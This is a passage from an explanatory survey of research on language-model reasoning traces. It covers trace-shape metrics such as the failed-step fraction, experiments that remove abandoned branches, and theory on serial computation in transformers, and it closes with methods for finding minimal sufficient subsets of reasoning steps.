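Jiang and colleagues tested how well the shape of a trace predicts whether its answer is correct. For each of five reasoning models and four benchmarks, they collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses. They trained one classifier on length alone and another on the trees that LCoT2Tree produced, then tested both on held-out responses, where guessing would be right half the time. The figures below average the results over the five models. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and MMLU-Pro covers many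 academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Prediction from length | Prediction from tree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (hardest level) | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| GPQA | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0% | 72.5% |

The trees helped most on MMLU-Pro, where length was a weak predictor of correctness, and added almost nothing on LiveCodeBench. The researchers also examined which parts of a tree led to the classifier's prediction and found that over-branching was a common sign of a wrong answer.

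The samples balanced correct and incorrect responses but did not hold the question fixed. A hard question can lead a model to try many branches and also to fail, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising traces from hard questions. The two classifiers also differed in model type as well as data. The length classifier was a simple model with one input, while the tree classifier was a neural network that could combine many features.

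Berdoz and colleagues found clear signs of the same problem in their graphs of puzzle claims. They correlated features of each graph with the share of its claims that were true. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

| Feature | Correlation with share of true claims |
|---|---|
| Number of nodes | −0.67 |
| Width | −0.62 |
| Number of tokens | −0.58 |
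| Depth | −0.26 |
| η | +0.37 |

Size, width and token count were also strongly related to one another. The researchers conclude that all three mainly reflect difficulty, since harder puzzles lead to longer traces, larger graphs and more false claims.

The researchers' efficiency measure, η, was the only feature with a positive correlation, given elsewhere in the paper as 0.33. It had almost no relationship with token count, so it provides information that length doesn't. But the correlation pools puzzles of different sizes, and it concerns the truth of individual claims in puzzles that the model solved. In failed attempts at Tents, η was less than half as high as in successful ones. This doesn't show that concentrated reasoning caused the success, because a model that finds the solution early has less need to explore further.

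In one study of prompting methods, more complex reasoning structures appeared to produce more accurate answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with two methods in which a model explores several lines of reasoning, arranged as a tree or a graph. They turned each step into a point in space and counted the loops the points formed. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 67% for the chain to 75.5% for the tree and 79% for the graph, while the average number of loops rose from 0.08 to 0.70. But successful answer paths, taken on their own, tended to be simpler.

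These results concern the prompting methods more than the shape of any one trace. The tree and graph methods give a model more attempts, which could raise accuracy by itself. Li and colleagues also used a different formula for each method to add position information to each point, so some of the difference in shape comes from the measurement.

### The failed-step fraction

Researchers can reduce the effect of difficulty by comparing several traces that one model wrote for the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* for ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B. They used 300 problems from US mathematics competitions, 50 at each of six difficulty levels, and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 16 times.

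Claude 3.7 Sonnet then drew each trace as a graph and marked the nodes that belonged to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction, or FSF, is

FSF = number of failed nodes / number of all nodes

"Failed" here means that the model abandoned the branch, not that the step was wrong. If the model had stopped at step 3 of the nine-step example and answered 20, the FSF would be zero because the model would have abandoned no branches.

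In the full example, the model abandons step 3 but reuses steps 1 and 2. If each numbered step is a node, only step 3 has failed and the FSF is 1/9, or about 0.11. Counting the whole first attempt (steps 1 to 3) as failed would give 3/9, or about 0.33. The check in steps 7 and 8 adds two nodes that did not fail, which lowers the FSF from 1/7, or about 0.14, to 1/9. A trace can therefore have a low FSF and still contain a lot of unnecessary text.

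For each question, Feng and colleagues subtracted the average FSF of the 16 traces from the FSF of each trace. They did the same for correctness, scoring a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Suppose the traces for a question have an average FSF of 0.4 and a quarter of them are correct. A correct trace with an FSF of 0.1 then gets −0.3 for FSF and +0.75 for correctness. They then correlated these differences across all questions. A hard question can't affect the correlation just by having many branches and few correct answers, because the subtraction removes both averages.

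Traces with a lower FSF were more accurate in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. For most models, shorter traces were also more accurate. The same was true of traces with a smaller share of text spent reviewing earlier work, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. Of the three measures, FSF had the strongest and most consistent relationship with accuracy, and the relationships were clearest on the harder mathematics problems. The position of the first failed step made little or no difference.

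This comparison controls for differences between questions, but traces for the same question can still differ in how well they begin. A model that starts with a poor idea may abandon more branches and may also be more likely to end with a wrong answer. The number of abandoned steps would then reflect the poor start rather than cause the wrong answer.

Feng and colleagues next used FSF to choose among answers, sampling 64 traces for each AIME 2025 problem and taking the answer from the trace with the lowest FSF. This raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over choosing at random, and it also helped every model on GPQA-Diamond. They describe the gain as causal evidence, but choosing a trace changes only which finished answer counts, so any feature correlated with correct answers would help, even if it had no effect on whether they were correct.

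The same is true of the results in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, which trained a language model to score traces. The training data was 103,000 pairs of correct traces, in each of which DeepSeek-V3.2 had judged one trace to be better reasoned, so the scorer had no direct examples of how right and wrong answers differ. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 traces raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 44.7% to 64.0%. The scores reflect the quality of individual steps as well as the organisation of the trace, so shape may account for only part of the gain.

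### Removing abandoned branches

Feng and colleagues also tested the effect of abandoned branches by editing traces. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B and located the first and last abandoned branch in each. They prepared three versions of the text up to that point: one with the branch, one without it, and one with a short summary in its place. The model continued each version eight times. The table gives the share of these continuations that reached the correct answer.

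| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 percentage points. The question and the earlier text were the same and only the branch differed, so this is evidence that the branch itself lowered the success rate. In three of the four comparisons, replacing the branch with a summary kept most of the gain, so telling the model about the failed attempt did much less harm than leaving its full text in place.

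In Lee and colleagues' graphs of reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had dropped that line of reasoning. The editing experiment suggests that dropped text can still affect the answer without serving as a premise for it, because the model continues to process text it has rejected.

The size of the effect is harder to judge, because every trace in the experiment ended in a wrong answer. Among traces that fail, the chance of success falls on average as the trace goes on, whatever text comes in between. Returning to an earlier point would therefore tend to raise the success rate even if abandoned branches were no worse than other text. Researchers could separate the two effects by removing equally long passages that the model did not abandon. They could also remove abandoned branches from correct traces, where a failed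 attempt may have helped the model rule something out.

### The shape of traces from 2026 models

Some recent models produce traces with far fewer branches. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, used LCoT2Tree to measure traces from four frontier models on competition mathematics. Width is the largest number of nodes at any one level of the tree, and depth is the furthest level the trace reaches. The table gives the median for each measure, with the range of the middle half of traces in brackets.

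| Model | Width | Depth | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 (3–9) | 11 (8.8–15) | 27 (17.8–44) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 (5–19.3) | 11 (10–13) | 60 (29.8–90.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 (5–44) | 12 (9–14) | 96 (28.5–220.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 (9–49.3) | 13 (10–15) | 136 (44.8–234.8) |

The trees have similar depths, so the solutions pass through a similar number of stages. The models differ mainly in how often they return to a stage or try something else there. GPT-6 Astra's median tree has about a fifth as many nodes as Claude Sonnet 5's. Tree size also varies a lot within each model. A quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's trees have no more than 28.5 nodes, which is close to Astra's median.

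Luo and colleagues found that all four models divided their traces among activities such as analysis, planning and verification in broadly similar proportions, so leaving out one kind of activity, such as checking, doesn't explain why Astra's trees are small. A tree contains only what the model wrote, so a narrow one could mean that the model made fewer false starts or that it wrote fewer of them down.

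## The case that exploring and checking produce the answer

A model may need dead ends and checks to reach an answer, even when the answer can be justified without them. Similarly, a proof needs only the steps that justify its conclusion, but finding those steps can take much more work, most of which the finished text usually leaves out. Traces with many abandoned branches tend to end in wrong answers, and cutting such a branch can raise the chance of success, but this doesn't show that models would do better without exploring.

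### Finding an answer and justifying it

One multiplication is enough to show that 8,051 is 83 × 97. A person who looks for the factors by dividing by each prime in turn will fail 22 times, from 2 up to 79, before 83 works. All 22 failed divisions could be deleted from the finished page without weakening the result, but the person didn't know in advance that 83 would work. Similarly, deleting steps from a model's finished trace tests whether the remaining steps support the answer, not whether the model could have found it without the deleted steps.

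How much searching a problem takes also depends on the method. Someone who notices that 8,051 = 90² − 7² can factor it in one line as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Even when a trace contains a long search, a better method might have made that search unnecessary.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell et al., 2025) develops the argument with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A set of points lies in the plane, with no three on one line. A line turns around one of the points until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting point and line would make every point a pivot infinitely often. The proof is a few sentences long and needs no advanced theory, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, while those who succeeded experimented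 with the geometry.

The proof begins with a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups. The reason for this choice becomes clear only later, when the proof follows the line as it turns. A person writing the proof from beginning to end must already know the plan. Xiang and colleagues represent the process as

q → z_1 → … → z_K → (s_1, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, the z's are exploratory thoughts, the s's are the steps of the written solution and a is the answer. Textbooks print the s's and mostly leave out the z's, so a model trained on them sees solutions without the search behind them. Xiang and colleagues argue that reasoning models write the z's into their traces. They point to a mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI's o1 models, early reasoning models, generally had a larger lead over other models on harder problems. That pattern fits the argument, but the o1 models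 also differed from the others in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate exploration.

### Written steps as serial computation

The design of transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, gives another reason to expect written steps to matter. A transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers, and within each layer it can process all the question's tokens at once. A longer question adds parallel work but no layers in which one result can build on another. Each token the model writes does add such layers, because the model then runs again from the first layer with that token in its input. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of dependent results can pass through at most 60 layers if the model answers immediately, but about 60,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens.

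Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what researchers have proved about this difference. The theorems concern yes-or-no questions about an input of n tokens. The number of layers stays fixed as n grows, and the model's internal numbers have on the order of log n bits. Two classes of problem mark the limits:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and majority.
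- PTIME contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is polynomial in n.

One result shows that transformers can solve exactly the problems in PTIME when they write a trace of polynomial length. Without a trace, they can solve only problems in TC⁰. The table shows that the length of the trace matters.

| Length of the trace | Problems the transformer can solve |
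|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Order of log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Order of n | Only problems solvable in time of order n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in PTIME |

The last two rows assume average-hard attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Deployed models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight.

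The proof for the last row shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token of the trace records one action of the machine, so the trace serves as the machine's memory. The transformer finds the symbol under the machine's head by adding up the earlier movements to get the head's position, then looking up what the machine last wrote there.

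A simpler case is a question that lists n shuffles of five cards and asks for the final order. A trace can give the order after each shuffle, so each step needs only the previous order and the next shuffle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this kind of task and proves that a trace of T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates.

To show that a trace gives a model an advantage, these theorems generally assume that PTIME is larger than TC⁰, which most researchers believe but nobody had proved as of August 2026. If the model's internal numbers have a fixed number of bits, the advantage is proved without that assumption. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which proved several of the results, leaves open whether training would find them.

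The added steps don't have to explore or check anything, which is a more important limit for the present question. A direct calculation with no mistakes gains just as much depth. Some kinds of exploration gain little from the added depth, since a model could in principle test many possible prime divisors of 8,051 in parallel. The argument applies best when the model uses one failed attempt to choose the next.

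*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that real models use a trace for serial work. The researchers scattered up to 20 similar records through a long passage and asked models to count them. When models answered directly on passages of 1,000 tokens, their median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Across passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, writing a trace first raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

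When the models wrote a trace, they usually listed the records one at a time. Shan and colleagues could read the running count from Qwen3-8B's hidden states 98% of the time at the items listed in the trace, compared with 46% at the records in the passage when the model answered directly. Experiments that altered the internal states suggested that the model updated a counter as it went along, even when it didn't number the items. The analysis of hidden states left out passages of self-reflection, so it supports the value of writing steps in order but provides little evidence about checking.

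### Teaching models to explore

If exploring and checking help produce answers, models that already do both should gain more from training that rewards correct answers. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They applied the same reinforcement learning to two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

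Before this training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these four habits explained the gap, Gandhi and colleagues first trained the models briefly on example traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One set of examples had all four habits, one had only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one other habit. There were also two control sets, one with empty traces and one with meaningless placeholder tokens matched in length to the examples with all four habits.

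After training on examples with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen or more. When trained on either control set, it stayed at about 30–35%, so extra tokens alone didn't help. Examples that showed all four habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking and reduced the other two habits.

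This is good evidence that the habits help a model learn. But every successful set of examples included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking would help on its own. Countdown also suits trial and error unusually well. Gandhi and colleagues partly addressed this by training Llama on mathematical web pages, though they still tested it on Countdown. Llama again matched Qwen after training on pages rich in the four habits, while pages with few of the habits gave little benefit.

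The way Qwen checked its work also changed during training. It began by writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later tried one combination after another without judging them in words. It still needed to try options, but no longer needed to write down its checks.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from another model, which raised its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then repeated the training with damaged versions of those traces.

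Changes to the content of the steps had surprisingly little effect. Accuracy was 63.1% with traces that ended in wrong answers, 62.0% with 70% of the digits replaced at random, and 63.0% after the removal of all phrases such as "wait". It collapsed to 2.7% only when the researchers randomised every digit. Damage to the order or connection of steps was usually more harmful:

| Change to the training traces | One third of steps | Two thirds of steps | All steps |
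|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

The closest comparison of search with justification is the case where the researchers deleted every exploratory step from each trace but kept the full worked solution that followed. Training on these solutions alone made the model less accurate than it was before training. This fits the argument that a model can't learn to find solutions just by training on finished ones. But the model also wrote much shorter responses, so it lost serial computation as well as exploration.

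Shuffling or replacing steps avoids that problem because responses stayed long. Models trained on shuffled traces began more than 92% of their responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. They had learned the wording of exploration without its function. But shuffling also disrupts ordinary calculations, so the result shows that steps must follow from one another, whether or not they are exploratory. Altering a third of the steps did no more harm than several of the changes to content, so the contrast between structure and content is clear only when the structural damage is severe.

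Both training experiments test what a model learns from traces, not whether a particular dead end or check changed the answer in a given trace.

### When a trace makes answers worse

The theory of serial computation suggests that traces should help most on problems that need many dependent steps. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found the opposite in one setting. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, where formulas join simple claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Each had a proof that it was true or false. They trained some models to write the proof before the verdict and others to give the verdict directly. They trained all the models on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements that needed longer proofs.

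The statements came from four families, which differ in breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Depth is the number of steps in a proof, including dead ends in the search that found it. In the title, a round loaf stands for the broad, shallow families and a long loaf for the narrow, deep ones.

Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad families, but direct answers were more accurate on the two narrow ones. The gap reached 50 percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter model on the deepest family, which concerns fitting pigeons into too few holes.

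When the models reached a verdict, those that wrote proofs generally made fewer mistakes, but on deep problems they often kept writing without reaching one. Direct models avoided this problem, and in a narrow family they may also have been able to rely on patterns that the statements shared. These results show that a trained model can fail to carry out a long search even when its training data includes complete searches with backtracking. They don't contradict the theorems, which show what a transformer can compute with suitable weights.

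Tong and colleagues looked for a possible cause in a simpler task. Symbols form separate chains, and a one-layer transformer must decide whether one symbol leads to another. The direct model sees only the two symbols, while the trace model first lists the other symbols in a chain. If the network's width doubles, the direct model can handle chains about twice as long, but the trace model only about 1.4 times as long. The relevant symbol becomes harder to pick out as the list grows. However, as the number of chains rises, the trace model stays accurate on distances not seen in training, while the direct model's accuracy falls.

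The Kempner Institute's summary for general readers, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), emphasizes this dilution of information by long traces. The full paper more cautiously presents dilution as a finding about the simple task and identifies failure to finish as an important problem in the logic experiments. The models also learned from fixed formal proofs, so the results may not carry over to models that develop their own traces through reinforcement learning.

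### Checks during the work

Local verification checks a step during the work, and global verification checks the whole solution after a first answer. Lee and colleagues found 19.1 local checks per trace and 6.1 global ones. Studies that cover only what happens after the first answer therefore miss most of the checking.

Many local checks change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes checks that confirm an earlier result from those that find an error and alter the reasoning. Lee and colleagues studied cases in which a later step explicitly corrected an earlier one. They found that 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of the corrections. The corrections were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20%, compared with 5% for the original steps).

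The rise from 64% to 84% is encouraging. But if both figures describe the same pairs of steps, both steps must have been judged correct in at least 48% of pairs, even though one was supposed to correct the other. Some corrections may have only refined a correct statement. The language model that judged each step saw only the earlier steps linked to it, so it may also have accepted conflicting statements that rested on different premises. Other pairs may have been mislabeled.

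The difference between 20% and 5% is partly expected, because a model that replaces a step normally continues from the replacement. It shows that the written argument later uses the correction. To show that the correction changed the answer, researchers would have to remove it and let the model continue.

Checking can only work if models can recognise their mistakes, and some evidence suggests that they can. In Lee and colleagues' traces from mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that the model commented on positively were correct, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones. The comments therefore give some indication of whether a step is correct, but a model that discarded every step it criticised would lose many correct ones.

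Finding where an error began is harder. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a theory in which reflection helps by locating early mistakes. The researchers tested that assumption by inserting one error into chains of arithmetic and equation solving and asking a small model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, to find the earliest wrong step. The model sometimes identified the exact step and sometimes chose a later one. However, it had been told to look for an error, unlike a model working on an ordinary problem.

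### Checks after a first answer

Global checks have a weaker record. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every place where a trace reached a possible answer, and people who checked a sample of these marks judged 94% of them correct. The paper calls the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection.

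The nine-step example reaches 20 in step 3, 19 in step 6 and 19 again in step 8, so its first reflection is corrective and its second is confirmatory. In the real traces, more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

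The low rate of correction partly reflects how often the first answer is already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first detected answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Later text therefore corrected about a fifth of the 19.1% of responses that were wrong at that point, after subtracting any correct answers it spoiled. That estimate may be too high, because the detector could sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer. Stopping early also saved 29.9% of the tokens, so whether the later checks are worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer matters.

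*FoE* (2026) goes further, concluding that the first solution in a trace is the best one. Neither study shows that checking in general is useless, because the work before a first answer can include many local checks and abandoned branches. Kang and colleagues count all of that work as part of the first try.

Their training experiments suggest that traces with more checking can improve this earlier work. They cut correct traces at each appearance of the answer, from the first to the sixth, and trained two models on each version, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Average accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest versions than on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

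Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflections expose a model to more ways of solving each problem. If so, the reflections are useful for training even when they don't change their own trace's answer. They also varied the share of training traces that correct a wrong answer, from none to all, but a larger share didn't make the models better at correcting themselves.

The pattern was similar for reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution from later reflections grew by only 0.3 and 0.1. Better local checking could explain part of the improvement in first answers, but these measurements can't separate it from better calculation or a better choice of method.

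### What happens to wrong steps

Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% fed into a wrong final answer, and 6.0% fed into a correct one.

If a trace is a search, the 79.6% could be a sign that the search works, because the model tries things and doesn't build its answer on the ones that fail. But this reading needs a comparison with correct steps, because if about 80% of those also had no connection to the answer, the model would be dropping right and wrong steps at the same rate. Missed links in the graphs could also inflate the 79.6%.

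Someone who thinks a few steps are enough can use the same number to argue that much of the trace is unnecessary. The factoring example fits both readings. The 22 failed divisions aren't connected to the final multiplication, yet a person using that method had to work through them. A graph of the finished argument can't show whether an unconnected step helped the model find its answer.

Some errors in the written steps don't change the answer. If step 7 of the nine-step example had given the number as 419,340 instead of 419,430, the number would still lie between 2^18 and 2^19, and the answer would still be 19 bits. The 6.0%, where the answer was right despite a wrong premise, is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the written steps don't carry the reasoning.

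About seven in ten of the wrong steps that did connect to a final answer led to a wrong answer. We would expect this if models usually rely on the premises they write down. Question difficulty could again explain part of the pattern.

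## The case that a small subset of steps is enough

A model may need many steps to find an answer, but only a few of them to give the same answer again. Several research groups have tested this by deleting or altering steps in finished traces. They report that from about 30% to more than 80% of steps make little difference, depending on the model, the questions and the test.

### Sufficient subsets and minimal cores

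Chowdhury and Manocha write a trace as z = (r_1, …, r_T), where T is the number of steps. For any selection of steps S, z_S is the text of those steps in their original order. They give the model the question x and the text z_S, and take the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. S is a sufficient subset if the result matches that of the whole trace. They define a match in two ways:

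- Answer-preserving sufficiency: the most probable answer is the same.
- Distribution-preserving sufficiency: the probabilities of all the answers are nearly the same, so that D(p(· | x, z_S), p(· | x, z)) ≤ ε. Here D is the KL divergence and ε is a small tolerance, such as 0.10.

Suppose that, given the whole trace, the model assigns "19" a probability of 95% and "20" a probability of 5%. A subset that changes these to 60% and 40% preserves the answer, because "19" is still more likely. Its divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05), or about 0.56, so it fails the stricter test. Neither test depends on whether the answer is correct, because both only compare the model's output given the subset with its output given the whole trace.

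A minimal core is a sufficient subset with the fewest possible steps. If it has |S*| of the trace's T steps, the removable share of the trace is 1 − |S*|/T. A trace can have several minimal cores. The core is empty if the model would give the same answer without any trace.

To score single steps, Chowdhury and Manocha use leave-one-out necessity:

Δ_t = ℓ(x, z without r_t) − ℓ(x, z)

The loss ℓ is usually −ln p, where p is the probability of the answer that the full trace gives. Δ_t is the increase in loss when step t is deleted, so if deleting a step lowers that probability from 98% to 49%, Δ_t is ln 2, or about 0.69. The method then sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total, which gives every step a share of the measured necessity. Zhai and colleagues use a coarser version, in which a step is critical if deleting it makes a correct answer wrong.

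### Greedy backward deletion

Finding a minimal core with certainty could require testing all 2^T subsets. Chowdhury and Manocha use a cheaper procedure:

1. Start with all the steps.
2. Delete each remaining step on its own and check whether the rest is still sufficient. Put the step back after the check.
3. For each deletion that passes, estimate the harm. This is the rise in loss or, for a model that doesn't reveal its probabilities, a score such as confidence in the answer.
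4. Permanently delete the step whose removal does the least harm. If several tie, choose by their position in the trace.
5. Repeat from 2 until no single deletion passes.

The procedure must end, because each round removes a step. No single step can be removed from the final subset, since the procedure would otherwise have deleted it. Chowdhury and Manocha call such a subset irreducible. For a ten-step trace, the procedure needs at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 checks, while checking every subset would take 1,024.

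An irreducible subset may still be larger than the minimal core, because permanently deleting a step early on can rule out the smallest subset.

### Deleting steps from the nine-step example

The trace about the binary length of 66666 shows how this happens. We set aside step 9, the final answer, and assume for now that the model answers 19 only if the remaining steps contain a complete derivation. The bit count uses steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, the derivation from the number's size uses only steps 7 and 8, and neither uses step 3.

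At the start, any of the eight steps can go, because at least one derivation stays complete. The result depends on which goes first:

| First deletion | Later deletions | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Step 7 | 8, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Both results are irreducible, but one has two steps and the other has five. A tiny difference in estimated harm in the first round would determine which result occurs.

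Leave-one-out necessity gives both derivations low scores, because each is still there when the other is deleted. Suppose the model gives 19 a probability of 98% with the full trace and 97% without step 6. The score for step 6 is then ln(0.98/0.97), or about 0.01, and step 8 gets a similarly low score. If deleting both steps lowered the probability to 30%, their joint score would be about 1.18. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge this limit and say the score measures the support a step provides that no other step does.

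Turning the scores into shares can hide how small they are. If step 6 scores 0.010 and the other seven steps score 0.001 each, the total is only 0.017. Step 6 still gets 59% of the measured necessity, and the top three steps together get 71%. Measured necessity can therefore be highly concentrated even in a trace where no single deletion matters.

The assumption about complete derivations was also generous, because a real model that reads "The answer is 19" can copy it. If the trace includes step 9, that step alone passes the answer-preserving test. Leaving it out doesn't solve the problem, because steps 6 and 8 also state 19 and either could pass alone.

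### Results on six benchmarks

Chowdhury and Manocha applied greedy deletion to traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. The ranges below cover all four models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is at the low end and GPT-5 at the high end for removable steps, answers kept and the top-three share.

| Benchmark | Average steps per trace | Steps removable | Answer kept | Necessity in top three steps |
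|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.7–9.8 | 51–61% | 90–96% | 70–80% |
| StrategyQA | 7.4–8.1 | 50–60% | 88–95% | 69–80% |
| MATH-500 | 12.3–13.7 | 41–53% | 84–90% | 59–69% |
| AMC23 | 9.8–10.9 | 39–52% | 81–90% | 58–69% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.8–8.7 | 36–49% | 76–84% | 55–66% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.2–11.4 | 34–47% | 77–85% | 53–64% |

Overall, they report that on average 46% of steps can be removed, the model keeps its original answer in 86% of cases, and the top three steps account for 65% of the measured necessity. Three steps chosen at random from a trace of average length would account for about 30%. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would keep its answer about half the time.

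The 86% is puzzling because the procedure accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same, so every finished core should keep the answer. Chowdhury and Manocha don't explain the gap. They may have tested the finished cores again and sometimes gotten a different answer. In that case the original checks were noisy too, and some of the accepted deletions may have removed steps that the answer needed.

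With half the steps deleted, greedy deletion kept the answer in 79% of cases on four of the benchmarks, compared with 47% for random deletion. Deleting the steps with the lowest leave-one-out scores, without recalculating the scores after each deletion, kept it in 70%. Greedy deletion's large advantage over random deletion is to be expected, because it checks the model's answer at every stage.

The removable share also depends on the sufficiency criterion, the difficulty of the question and the prompt. It fell from 46% to 39% under distribution-preserving sufficiency with a tolerance of 0.10, and to 34% with a tolerance of 0.05. It was 58% on easy questions and 34% on hard ones, where the cores kept the answer only 69% of the time. Prompting for concise reasoning shortened traces from 9.8 steps to 6.4 and reduced the removable share to 32%. The cores then averaged about 4.4 steps instead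 of 5.3, so the question alone doesn't determine the length of a core.

Chowdhury and Manocha also gave cores extracted with one model to another, using Qwen, Llama, Mixtral and GPT models. The receiving model gave the original answer 85% of the time on average, compared with 88% for full traces and 64% for random subsets of the same length. Cores therefore contain information that other model families can use. The experiment didn't test the receiving model on the question alone, so it's unclear how often that model would have given the same answer without the core. The receiving model could also have copied an answer stated in the core.

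### Removing the steps that state the answer

Chowdhury and Manocha keep the final answer separate from the trace, but they describe no safeguard against earlier steps that state it. In one of their examples, the question is to find a² + b² when a + b = 10 and ab = 21. Their core has three of the six steps: the identity for (a + b)², the substitution of the two numbers, and the result, "a² + b² = 100 − 42 = 58". A model given only the result would almost certainly answer 58, so the other two steps aren't needed to preserve the answer. The core looks more like a short valid solution than the smallest subset under their definition.

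Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) use several safeguards in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They keep only questions on which the full trace leads to the correct answer but the model gets at least four of five direct answers wrong. They then remove every "shortcut" step, which either states the answer or is enough on its own to produce it, and discard the trace if the remaining steps no longer give the correct answer. Finally, they cut the trace at the earliest point where the text so far is enough to give the correct answer, and look for a core within that prefix.

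They also require the core to be text that the model might plausibly write. They measure this with perplexity (PPL), which is higher when the model finds a text less predictable:

Attainability(S) = 1 − [PPL(S) − PPL(full trace)] / [PPL(direct answer) − PPL(full trace)]

Each perplexity is conditioned on the question, and "direct answer" means the correct answer with no reasoning before it. If the full trace has a perplexity of 2 and the direct answer has a perplexity of 12, a subset with a perplexity of 3 scores 0.9. That subset would pass the threshold of 0.8, but one with a perplexity of 5 would score 0.7 and fail. A subset must also lead to the correct answer in at least four of five samples.

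In the nine-step example, steps 6, 8 and 9 would be removed as shortcuts because all three contain 19. The model would then have to work out 19 from the remaining steps. It might do so from step 7 alone, by finding which powers of two the number lies between.

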